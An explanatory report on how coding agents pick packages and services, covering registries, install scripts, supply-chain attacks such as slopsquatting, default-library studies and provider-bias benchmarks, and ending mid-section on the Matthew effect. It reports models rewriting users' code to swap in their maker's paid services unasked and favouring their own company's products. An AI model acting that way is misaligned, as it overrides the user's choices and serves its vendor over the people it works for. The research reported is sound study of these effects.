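# How coding agents choose software packages, and the supply chain risks that follow

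## Packages, registries and what a coding agent decides

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands and install software for a developer. Much of what it builds depends on packages, which are reusable pieces of code that other people have published under a name. The agent therefore routinely decides which outside code goes into a program, a decision developers used to make themselves. The choice affects security because whoever controls a package can run code inside every program that uses it.

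### Packages, registries and manifests

A developer who needs to resize images will rarely write the code from scratch, because somebody has usually published a package that does the job. The developer installs it by typing one command with its name. The command starts a package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, which downloads the package from a registry, a public service that stores packages and supplies them by name. Python's registry is PyPI. JavaScript's is also called npm, and it held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues reported in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that anyone with an npm account could also publish a package with a single command, and that nobody systematically vetted the code.

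A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest, a text file such as package.json for npm or requirements.txt for Python. Each entry gives a package's name and usually either an exact version or a range of acceptable versions. The packages in the manifest are the project's direct dependencies. The packages that these need, directly or through other packages, are its transitive dependencies. Transitive dependencies far outnumber direct ones. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports that the median GitHub project using npm has 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones in production, or 848 transitive ones if the count includes tools that only its developers need.

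Because a version range can match different releases on different days, two people who install the same project may end up with different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the tree, as npm's *package-lock.json* documentation explains. But Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out that it also keeps the fix for a known flaw out of the project until somebody regenerates the file.

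The most commonly cited estimate of this trust also comes from Zimmermann and colleagues. They mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages up to April 2018, then counted how many other packages each one brings along and how many people can publish to at least one of those. On average, installing an npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Researchers still quote the number, most recently in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). It is old, though, and a typical package is probably well below the average. Among the 41,516 popular packages in *Pinning Is Futile*, the mean was about 66 transitive dependencies and the median only 11, so a minority of packages with very large dependency trees accounts for much of the total.

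### Code that runs on installation

Installing a package often just copies files, but an npm package can also include install scripts, which are commands that the package manager runs during installation. For most of npm's history, it ran these scripts automatically, including those of transitive dependencies, with all the permissions of the user who ran the install. A malicious script could read that user's files and send them elsewhere. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) argues that very few packages need to run install scripts automatically, and that those are mostly add-ons that compile C or C++ code for the user's machine.

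npm changed this default in July 2026. From version 12 onwards, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced, dependencies' install scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. The developer lists the pending scripts, approves the ones to trust, and npm writes the approved list into package.json; GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) sets out the procedure. The rival package managers pnpm and Bun already blocked such scripts.

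By default, installing Python packages with pip involves running arbitrary code from them, according to the pip documentation's *Secure installs*. Whether this happens in a given case depends on the package's format. pip only unpacks a wheel, which is a prebuilt archive, but it has to build a source distribution on the user's machine, and the build runs code that the package's author wrote. A project can refuse source distributions. If it does not, a single one anywhere in the dependency tree is enough to run its author's code during installation, as the security company Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* points out.

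Blocking install scripts mostly delays the package author's code. Once the program loads the package, that code runs with the program's permissions, because JavaScript doesn't isolate packages from the application that uses them. With a coding agent the delay may be short. Agents build and run a project right after adding a dependency, as Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus noted in *YUL* (2026), a paper about a tool that checks agents' dependencies against the registry.

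### Four decisions in one request

In a coding agent, a program called the harness runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model sends a final message. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Every call passes through the harness, which can also block it and send the model an explanation instead of the result.

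An install command is one such call. An agent can also add a dependency by writing a new line into the manifest. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular GitHub repositories. Of these dependency changes, 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version. People made more dependency changes per pull request (63,785 in 6,618), but people and agents may have been working on quite different tasks.

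Adding a package involves four decisions: whether to use a dependency at all, which one to use, what its exact name is, and which version to install. For example, a small firm has a Python web application that shows customers their invoices, and its developer asks a coding agent to add a button that exports an invoice as a PDF.

The agent may not need a new package. It could use the browser's print function or a suitable library already in the project. Sharma and colleagues built 60 tasks around popular packages, never mentioning a dependency in the request, and ran each task three times. When their tool was not installed, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 34 of the 180 runs without declaring any dependency, including 21 of the 30 runs on npm tasks.

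Suppose the agent does want a package for the invoices. ReportLab, WeasyPrint and fpdf2 can all produce PDFs from Python, and the developer has named none of them, so the choice depends on the model's habits. If it picks fpdf2, the library itself is small, but PyPI's *fpdf2* page lists Pillow, which handles images, and fontTools, which handles fonts, as its dependencies. Both enter the firm's application as transitive dependencies, and neither the developer nor the agent has considered them.

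The agent now has to write the exact name. In Python, the name used to install a package with pip can differ from the name used to import it in code. Pillow, for example, is imported as PIL, a name it kept from the project it grew out of so that existing users could switch with little effort. Similarly, the manifest has to contain fpdf2, but the code that loads it is "from fpdf import FPDF". An agent that worked backwards from that line would install fpdf, an older and separate package on PyPI, and the firm would get an outdated library. That mistake is harmless, but others may not be. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* makes clear that no rule ties the two names together. Install names must be unique within a registry, but several packages may share an import name. Anyone who installs a package by its import name may therefore get an unintended package,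 or a malicious one.

The agent's last decision is which version to install. If it runs the install command with only the package name, pip fetches the latest release, as Li and Gao (2025) explain in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*. If it adds a version number that the model generates from its training data, that release may be years old, and sometimes it never existed.

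### Where a person used to look

Before coding agents, the developer would have made all four decisions, in places where a mistake might have been noticed. A developer looking for a PDF library would probably have compared a few, opened the page of one and copied the install command from it. Copying the name from the package's own page makes it very unlikely that the name does not exist. These steps did not include inspecting the code, however. *How pip users think about security*, in the pip documentation, reports that less than 7% of participants in its user research audited the packages they installed.

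A developer who asks a coding agent for a PDF export may see only the finished button. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, which include what code to write and which commands to run. Each user message set off around ten actions on average. In the PDF example, the developer decides to add the export, and the agent names the package in one of those actions.

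A harness can ask for permission before each command, but Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the permission requests with an automated check by a second model, by default on its individual and team plans. By Anthropic's own figures, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had planted, while 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, whereas an install command with a plausible but wrong package name looks like any other install command.

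The automated check, at least when it was introduced, was stricter about package names that the agent had chosen itself. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted default rules that let the agent install packages already declared in the manifest, provided that it had not edited the manifest in the same session. This permission did not cover names the agent had chosen, and the stated reason was supply chain risk. A person may also notice the new line in the manifest when reviewing the finished change, but by then the package has probably run on the developer's machine.

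### Attacks older than coding agents

Attackers were abusing registries long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package with a name very close to a popular package's and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. Dependency confusion targets companies that keep private packages in an internal registry. The attacker publishes a package with the same name as a private one on the public registry, and a package manager that searches both registries may fetch the attacker's package.

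An attacker who takes over a genuine package can reach even users who get its name right. The attacker gains the right to publish new releases, or slips code into the project before its maintainer publishes one, and people who update then receive the malicious version. Zimmermann and colleagues describe two cases from npm. The event-stream attacker persuaded the maintainer to grant publishing rights, while the attack on eslint-scope in July 2018 used a maintainer's compromised credentials. Attackers have continued to compromise popular packages this way. In 2021 someone hijacked ua-parser-js, which had 7 million weekly downloads, to deliver malware, and in 2026 a compromised release of the JavaScript library axios brought in a second package whose install script planted a remote-access trojan.

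Typosquatting and dependency confusion both exploit a mismatch between the name in a command or manifest and the package somebody meant. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name because language models tend to invent it. This exploits the same mismatch, but the error comes from the model.

### Two separate risks

When agents choose packages, too many programs may come to depend on the same real one. If a few models handle a large share of all requests for a PDF export, and they favour the same library, a flaw in that library or a takeover of it affects all the resulting programs at once. Dependencies were already heavily concentrated when human developers chose them, so the question is how much agents add. In March 2016 the removal of left-pad, a tiny npm utility, made a large percentage of npm's packages unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly. By 2018 each of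 the five most widely used packages had more than 134,000 others depending on it, directly or indirectly.

A program may also name a package that does not exist. This mistake can cause harm even if no other program makes it. The install fails while the name is unregistered, but once an attacker registers it, the same command installs the attacker's code.

The two problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Checking that every package name exists in the registry would catch invented names that nobody has registered, but it would not change how many projects choose fpdf2. An agent restricted to the most popular packages would seldom install an invented name, but the restriction would increase the concentration.

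## Which libraries and services agents choose by default

When the developer in the invoice example asks for a PDF export without naming a library, the agent has to choose one. A default choice is the library, tool or service that a model picks when the request doesn't specify one. Models generate text partly at random, so a single pick is weak evidence of a default. Researchers therefore repeat the request, often in different words, and check whether the model keeps making the same choice.

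A default may still be the right choice if the project's requirements support it. One way to test this is to change the requirements and see whether the agent's pick changes too. For example, fpdf2 would suit a firm that needs PDF invoices with a simple layout and wants a small library. If the firm already had its invoices as web pages, WeasyPrint could convert the HTML to PDF, so the firm wouldn't have to lay them out again. An agent that picked fpdf2 in both cases would probably be choosing it by default, not because of the requirements.

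Popularity is different because it concerns what people use. A model may default to a popular library, but it may also pass over one that millions of developers have installed. Provider bias is a model's extra tendency to choose services from the company that made it or that company's partners. Google's models might often choose Google's cloud simply because every model does, so measuring the bias requires a comparison with models whose makers have no stake in the choice.

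### The habits of the 2024 models

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of which libraries models choose by default. It tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had no tools and returned code in response to one prompt per attempt. Each model attempted 525 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark three times, after the removal of every task whose description named a library from its reference solution. The prompt told the model to use at least one external library but did not specify which.

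All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Across all the tasks, each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, while the reference solutions used 34 in total. The models' count is therefore weak evidence of narrowness, although Twist and colleagues see a lack of diversity in it, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads by July 2025.

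The NumPy result is better evidence. Its headline figure, "up to 45%", is a share of the tasks in which a given model imported NumPy, not of all tasks. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of those tasks had a reference solution without NumPy. NumPy also appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. That count seems to include a task if any of the eight models imported NumPy, because the highest number for a single model is 165. Individual models imported it in 25% to 54% of the 305 tasks. A reference solution is only one way of doing a task, so these imports were not necessarily needless, and the prompt pushed the models towards using some library. When the researchers softened or dropped that instruction for two of the models, the same few libraries still dominated.

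Defaults were strongest when the models started a project from scratch. The researchers asked for the initial code of a database project with an ORM, which translates between a program's objects and database tables. Seven of the eight models used SQLAlchemy in all 100 of their responses, and the eighth used it in 99, although Python has several other ORMs, such as peewee and Pony. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018. Only three models used FastAPI at all, although it was gaining stars on GitHub much faster than Flask. Stars are a rough measure of interest, and a new library isn't necessarily a better one.

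Models' recommendations were a poor predictor of which libraries they used. Twist and colleagues had each model rank the best libraries for the same five projects and compared the ranking with how often the model had used each library. Only nine of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked FastAPI first for the web server but used Flask in 69% of its responses.

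This measure probably overstates the inconsistency for libraries. On the database project, every model recommended SQLAlchemy first and used it, yet none of the eight correlations was statistically significant, because there is almost nothing to rank when a model uses one library. The result for programming languages is clearer. Seven of the eight models ranked C++ first for a low-latency trading platform, but six of those seven then mostly wrote Python. Overall, in 7 of 40 cases, the language a model ranked first was also the one it used most. Two models were more consistent when the prompt told them to reason about the language, or rank the candidates, before writing code. In 23 of 30 such cases, they mostly used the language they ranked first.

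### What agents picked in 2026

A coding agent can read the project it is working on and install what it picks. The most detailed counts of agents' defaults come from Amplifying, a business through which Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati publish research on coding agents. It sells private versions of its benchmarks to developer-tool companies, and its reports advise them on getting agents to pick their products. It therefore gains if these companies believe that agents' picks decide sales, which is a reason to trust its commentary less than its counts, for which it publishes the data.

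The first survey, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), was run in February 2026. It used four small starter projects: a web application built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a Python service built with FastAPI, a React application that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code open requests such as "add user authentication", covering 20 categories of tool with five phrasings each. They repeated every request three times with each of three Claude models, resetting the project between runs, and collected 2,430 responses. Claude Code itself then extracted the main tool from each response, which worked for 2,073 of them. In more than half of the others, the agent had asked a question or requested permission before going ahead.

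In July, Amplifying published *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which repeated the earlier survey with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Of the 810 responses, 761 contained an identifiable pick. The table shows the most common pick in seven categories. Some of these picks are packages, and others are hosted services, which programs usually access through a package.

| Category | First survey (three models) | Repeat survey (Fable 5) |
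|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 | GitHub Actions, 55 of 55 |
| Payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 | Stripe, 21 of 21 |
| Test framework | Vitest, 101 of 171 | Vitest, 34 of 58 |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 73 of 125 | PostgreSQL, 24 of 45 |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 32 of 77 | Custom code, 16 of 28 |
| Authentication | Custom code, 52 of 109 | Custom code, 28 of 44 |
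| Feature flags (switches for single features) | Custom code, 55 of 80 | Custom code, 32 of 45 |

Popularity alone does not explain the agents' choices. In February, Claude Code gave 88 answers about managing the data in a React application and never picked Redux, a long-established library for that job, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. It picked Zustand, a smaller rival, 57 times.

Custom code was the most common answer overall in both surveys, at 12% of picks in February (252 of 2,073) and 21% of Fable 5's (163 of 761). Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the February cases by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine, so the true February share was probably a little lower. The increase still looks real. The three models from the first survey wrote custom code in 11% to 14% of their picks, while Opus 4.8, a close relative of Fable 5, did so in 20.5% on the same questions. But Amplifying collected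 the answers months apart, so changes to Claude Code may have contributed to the increase.

These percentages depend heavily on which categories a survey includes. In March 2026, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3, using 1,452 answers from five projects and 12 categories, most of them new. Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 33% of its answers, compared with 14% of its picks in the survey a month earlier. Codex did so in 28%. The two agents had the same most common answer in seven of the 12 categories, but in six of these it was custom code. The seventh was log aggregation, where both favoured Grafana.

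Software counted as "custom" can also have dependencies. In February, every login system that Claude Code built for the Python project counted as custom because it used no authentication service. But Ong and Vikati describe these systems as a combination of passlib, which hashes passwords, and python-jose, which handles login tokens, and both are PyPI packages. Fable 5's caches were closer to custom in the literal sense. When asked to add caching to the same project, it wrote a small in-memory cache with no dependencies, explaining that this suited a single-process program and that Redis could replace it later. Sonnet 4.5 had proposed Redis for the same request. Fable's answer looks more like a justified choice than a habit because it refers to the project's needs, although a home-made login system carries risks that a home-made cache does not.

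Fable 5's choices often depended on the project's stack, meaning the languages and frameworks it already uses. Its most common pick differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For sending email, it chose the service Resend in 86% of its picks for the Next.js application, but wrote its own code in 60% of those for the Python service. For deployment, it always chose Vercel, the company behind Next.js, for the Next.js application, and most often Docker for the Python service. A pooled figure such as "PostgreSQL, 24 of 45" can therefore hide differences between projects. PostgreSQL was the most common pick for the Next.js and Python projects, but Fable 5 chose Supabase more often for the browser-only application.

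All of these were small starter projects, where nearly everything was still undecided. Established projects leave less room for defaults. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that the dependencies agents added to established projects were mostly for testing and development.

### Where the defaults come from

In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong found no preferred frameworks in the published system prompts of Claude Code and Codex. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a harness sends to the model with every request. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to follow the project's conventions and use the libraries already there. A new project has few of either, and Ong concludes that the model then falls back on whatever was most common in its training data.

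A study of web APIs, rather than packages, offers some experimental support for this. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, such as five that supply weather forecasts. They wrote 100 requests for each group and had seven models choose from a list, rotating it so that every API came first equally often. If the models had no preferences, each API would have received a fifth of the picks. To reach that even split, 25% to 37% of picks, depending on the model, would have had to go to a different API.

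Blankenstein and colleagues then continued training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text saturated with the description of one API. The model's preference for that API grew, so repeated exposure can strengthen a default. However, the models mostly chose the API whose description best matched the wording of the request, which predicted their choices better than exposure did. Small edits to a description could change which API they chose.

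It is harder to establish whether frequency explains the defaults of commercial models, because outsiders cannot count how often a library occurs in the training data. Twist and colleagues found that every pair of their eight models ranked libraries similarly on the benchmark tasks, which is at least consistent with that explanation. They attribute the similarity to the public GitHub code that companies are likely to train on. But they doubt that raw frequency is enough, because Python had not historically been the most used language on GitHub, yet the models used it for 90% to 97% of the general programming tasks that left the language open. The developers may have favoured Python when they assembled the data, or in later training. Randomness in generation plays a small part at most, since increasing it barely changed which languages two of the models chose.

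Agents may also favor common libraries because they write better code for them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI support was better for popular languages and frameworks than for less popular ones. An agent that runs its own tests might then settle on the popular library because its code for that library works. The paper leaves open how much AI adds to the disparity that already existed.

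Ong and Vikati emphasize training recency more than any other explanation. They write that, within a stack, newer models pick newer tools. For the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose the ORM Prisma (2019) in 79% of cases and Drizzle (2022) in the rest, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. For background jobs in the Python project, Celery (2009) fell from 100% of choices with Sonnet 4.5 to zero with Opus 4.6.

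Amplifying's own later report undermines this account by listing the same training cutoff (the date of the newest training data), August 2025, for all three models in the February survey. A later cutoff therefore cannot explain why Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 differ. Opus 4.8 has a cutoff of January 2026 and, according to Amplifying, still sometimes sets up Prisma. The models may differ in the mix of their training data or in how Anthropic tuned them afterwards, but nobody has tested either explanation. The samples are also small, with at most 15 answers per model, category and project.

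The evidence that project context affects agents' choices is much stronger, because the surveys sent the same requests to different projects and got different top picks. But the projects differed in language, framework and purpose at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these the agent responded to. Some picks were also nearly predetermined, such as FastAPI for a project that already used it. Wording mattered less than project context, and the top pick stayed the same about 76% of the time across five phrasings of a question.

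Context also includes instructions that developers write for agents, such as a project file that specifies which state library to use. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) reported in June that no controlled experiment had tested whether general instructions of this kind change how often an agent uses a library at all, and they registered a plan for one. They intend to give Claude Code and Codex five staged projects, where each stage requires a choice between a library and custom code. The agents will work with no instruction file, with instructions to prefer existing libraries, or with instructions to prefer custom code. The plan also covers outright bans, lists of permitted libraries and tools for finding libraries.

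Search results could also affect which tools an agent recommends. An agent can take a recommendation from the model's memory, a web search, a page it fetches or an external search tool the developer has installed. In *Claude Code's Search Stack*, Ong identified all four routes in a snapshot of Claude Code's source code but could not tell how often the agent uses each. Ong proposed asking the same questions with different routes switched on but had not yet run that test. Software already installed on the machine might also make an agent favour one tool, and Ong had not isolated that effect either.

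### When a model favours its own company

In the March comparison of Codex and Claude Code, each agent recommended a product owned by its developer more often than the other agent did. Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of its answers about JavaScript runtimes and tooling, compared with 13% for Codex. OpenAI bought Statsig, a feature-flag service. Codex recommended Statsig in 27% of its answers about feature flags, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28% but never recommended it.

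These numbers suggest provider bias but cannot establish it, and Amplifying itself calls the gaps correlational. The Bun figures rest on only 30 answers per agent. Gaps of similar size also appeared where neither company owned the product. Claude Code picked Twilio for text messages and notifications in 59% of answers, compared with 25% for Codex, while Codex picked Cloudflare Workers 49% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude Code. Any two models will differ on some choices, and some of those differences will match ownership by chance.

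Earlier research found that models strongly preferred some cloud providers, but did not link those preferences to ownership. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of the 2024 generation with 17,014 prompts, covering 30 kinds of application that need an outside service. It uses "provider bias" to mean a preference for any provider, which is broader than the meaning used here. It measured this bias with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median index was 0.80. Google was each model's most frequent first choice across the 30 applications. Where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a suitable service, most of the models favoured Amazon.

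Market share did not explain the models' preferences. Microsoft Azure had about 23% of the cloud market and Amazon 32%, but the models' code for cloud hosting used Azure in 2% of cases and Amazon in more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that data selection and training also matter, but they had no access to either, so they do not draw a firm conclusion about the cause.

The researchers also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's without being asked. The study was prompted by a case in which one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote it to use Google's paid speech recognition. Gemini favored Google more than most of the other models did, but the study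 could not formally separate this from the models' general preference for Google.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built the VIBench benchmark for that purpose in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*. It contains 20 scenarios, such as storing files, translating text or sending messages between programs, in which several companies offer comparable services. They tested ten models, each tied to one of five groups of services: Google's, Amazon's, IBM's, Alibaba's, and those of Microsoft and OpenAI, which they grouped together because the two companies are partners. They used DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast as controls because their makers had no known tie to any of the five groups. They tested no Anthropic models, so the benchmark does not settle the question about Bun.

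Each scenario has four subtasks. In direct generation, a model wrote code for one subtask from a single prompt, which gave 15,600 answers. In agentic work, a model built a ten-file project inside a harness, with one core file for each subtask. Ten of the 13 models could do this, and they completed 2,000 runs. The researchers identified the provider from traces in the code, such as the package it imports. An answer that used two providers counted as half an answer for each.

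Provider bias in a scenario is then a subtraction:

bias = (the model's rate of choosing its own company's services) − (the controls' average rate of choosing those same services)

The benchmark averages this over all scenarios, weighting each by its number of answers. In direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services in 47.0% of its answers, while the three controls chose them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. The bias is 47.0 − 28.2 = 18.8 percentage points, the largest that Catal and colleagues measured in direct generation.

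The subtraction removes preferences that all models share. In the messaging scenario, every model tested wrote code for Google Cloud Pub/Sub, except Amazon's models, which used an Amazon service. Gemini's choice of Google adds nothing to its bias score, because the controls chose Google as well. The controls may have chosen it partly because the task was titled "Pub/Sub Messaging", which is nearly the name of Google's product.

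In direct generation, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias toward their own company's services, two showed practically none, and two significantly avoided those services (Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.5 points and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite by 13.8). The unweighted average bias across the ten models was only about 3 points. Models from the same company could also differ sharply, as Google's did.

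The effects were larger in agentic work. All seven tied models capable of it favoured their own company, by 2.4 to 39.2 percentage points. The table compares each model's rate with the controls' average, in per cent, for the five largest effects. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Direct: own rate | Direct: controls | Direct: bias | Agentic: own rate | Agentic: controls | Agentic: bias |
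|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 28.2 | +18.8 | 71.4 | 32.2 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9 | 25.7 | +12.2 | 53.1 | 22.3 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1 | 27.2 | +7.9 | 38.1 | 19.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8 | 28.2 | −4.5 | 48.5 | 32.2 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.2 | +0.5 | 26.8 | 19.9 | +6.9 |

For Google's and Amazon's models, most of the increase in bias comes from the models choosing their own company's services much more often as agents. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft and OpenAI services slightly less often as an agent than in direct generation, and its bias rose only because the controls' rate fell further. Three of the ten tied models dropped out of the agentic test because they lacked the necessary abilities. One was Nova-2 Lite, which had avoided its own company's services the most, so the selection of remaining models somewhat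 favours the finding that every model showed a positive bias.

Catal and colleagues repeated the agentic test in a second harness. The five effects in the table remained clearly positive, ranging from 8.1 to 37.2 points, but the small effects for IBM's and Alibaba's models disappeared.

When some models chose a provider early in a project, they often chose it again later. Each ten-file project included four later files for separate jobs that any provider's services could do, such as translating a message or checking it for unsafe content. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen Google in the first core file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in these later files. The figure was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini with Microsoft and OpenAI services, and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's.

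The 90.3% figure is limited evidence of lock-in. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for 71.4% of the core files anyway, and the measure doesn't compare these projects with ones that it started with another provider. Some of the persistence may therefore reflect a general tendency to choose Google rather than an effect of the first file. Staying with one provider can also be sensible, since the developer has only one account and bill to manage. Either way, a choice that nobody discussed can spread through a project and make it hard to switch providers.

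An option's position in a list could matter as much as the company tie. In one version of the agentic test, the prompt listed suitable services and allowed others. Four of the tied models together chose their own company's service for 67.3% of the core files when it came first in the list, 30.2% when it came last, and 0.7% when the list left it out. The main results come from lists in random order, so list position does not explain them.

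The controls rule out popularity among all models as the only reason Google's models choose Google's services. The size of the remaining bias depends on which controls are used, and there were only three, which chose Google at quite different rates. When run as agents, Mistral Large 3 chose Google for 41.8% of the core files and Grok-4.1 Fast for 17.8%. Measured against Mistral alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias would be about 30 percentage points instead of 39, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be about 7 instead of 16.

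The controls cannot show why the bias exists. Google could have tuned its models to promote its cloud, or it could have trained them on more of its own documentation and internal code than other companies' models were trained on. Either would produce the same behavior. Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent and leave the mechanism to future work.

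## Whether shared defaults create a monoculture

A software monoculture exists when so many programs share the same components that one failure affects them together. Coding agents with strong defaults could create one, but only if four things are true:

1. Agents make similar choices when developers leave the choice to them.
2. Those choices end up in software that people use.
3. Dependencies become more concentrated than they would be if people had kept choosing.
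4. Concentration makes losses larger, or makes more programs fail at the same time.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Agents could all pick the same PDF library and still change nothing, for example because developers would have picked it anyway.

### Measuring how similar the choices are

Agents agree closely in some categories and much less in others. In Amplifying's first survey, Claude Code picked GitHub Actions in 94% of its answers about automated testing and release, while its favourite caching tool, Redis, got 42%. A concentration index turns a set of shares like these into one number. It is the sum of the squared shares:

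H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index H equals 1 if every choice goes to one option and 1/n if n options split the choices equally. The effective number of options is 1/H, the number of equally popular options that would produce the same H.

GitHub Actions' share of 0.94, squared, is 0.884. The other 6% adds at most 0.06², or about 0.004, which would happen if it all went to one rival. The effective number of options is the inverse of the total, about 1.13, so the category has little more variety than one with a single tool. Test frameworks are less concentrated. Vitest took 59% of those picks, which puts the effective number between 1.9 and 2.9, depending on how its rivals divided the rest.

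These figures describe survey answers. The effect of agents' preferences on software also depends on what people choose and what share of the choices agents make. Suppose people split evenly between two libraries, which gives two effective options, while agents pick the first library 94% of the time. If agents make a fifth of all choices, the first library's overall share rises to 59% and the effective number of options drops only to 1.94. If agents make four fifths of the choices, the share rises to 85% and the effective number drops to 1.34.

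A shared default can reduce concentration for a while if agents favour the smaller rival, as Claude Code favours Zustand over Redux. Suppose that people chose Redux 90% of the time and Zustand 10%, and that agents chose Zustand 90% of the time and Redux 10%. If agents made half of the choices, each library would have half of the new projects, and the effective number of libraries would rise from 1.2 to 2. It would fall again only if agents came to make more than half of the choices.

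### How much of the code comes from agents

Agents already write a visible share of public code. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub that credited an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 600 most recent public pull requests in August and found signs of an agent in 21%. In its running total of 136.1 million commits and pull requests attributed to agents, 77% came from Claude Code and 91% from the top three agents.

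If one agent wrote most of this code, its defaults would matter far more than any other agent's. But both counts rely on visible traces such as optional credit lines, so the counts overrepresent agents that routinely add credit lines. Amplifying also counts Codex's work in pull requests and Replit's in commits, which Replit makes once per prompt, so its percentages are not market shares.

Agents leave fewer traces in the packages that other software relies on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 308,354 commits to the repositories behind each registry's most depended-on packages and found that 4.1% disclosed AI use. In 15 projects with many contributors, deliberately chosen to favour C, the share was about 1%. Both figures exclude undisclosed use, so actual use may be higher. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on GitHub, describes adoption as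 fast and broad, and its own estimates as probably too low.

Maintainers reject many of the pull requests in which agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* reports that they merged 57% of these, compared with 73% of all the agents' pull requests, though the new dependency may not have been the reason for a rejection. These figures come from public projects with reviewers, and a developer working alone may accept whatever the agent installs.

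### Two ways agents could increase concentration

The usual argument that concentration will grow rests on a feedback loop. Popular libraries appear more often in training data, so models write better code for them. Developers who work with agents then have more reason to use these libraries, and their projects become training data for the next models.

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, named after the idea that the rich get richer, tested whether models write better code for popular technologies. The researchers gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode, in nine languages, and submitted every answer to the site's automatic judge. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, solved 80% of the puzzles on the first attempt in Python, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, both niche languages.

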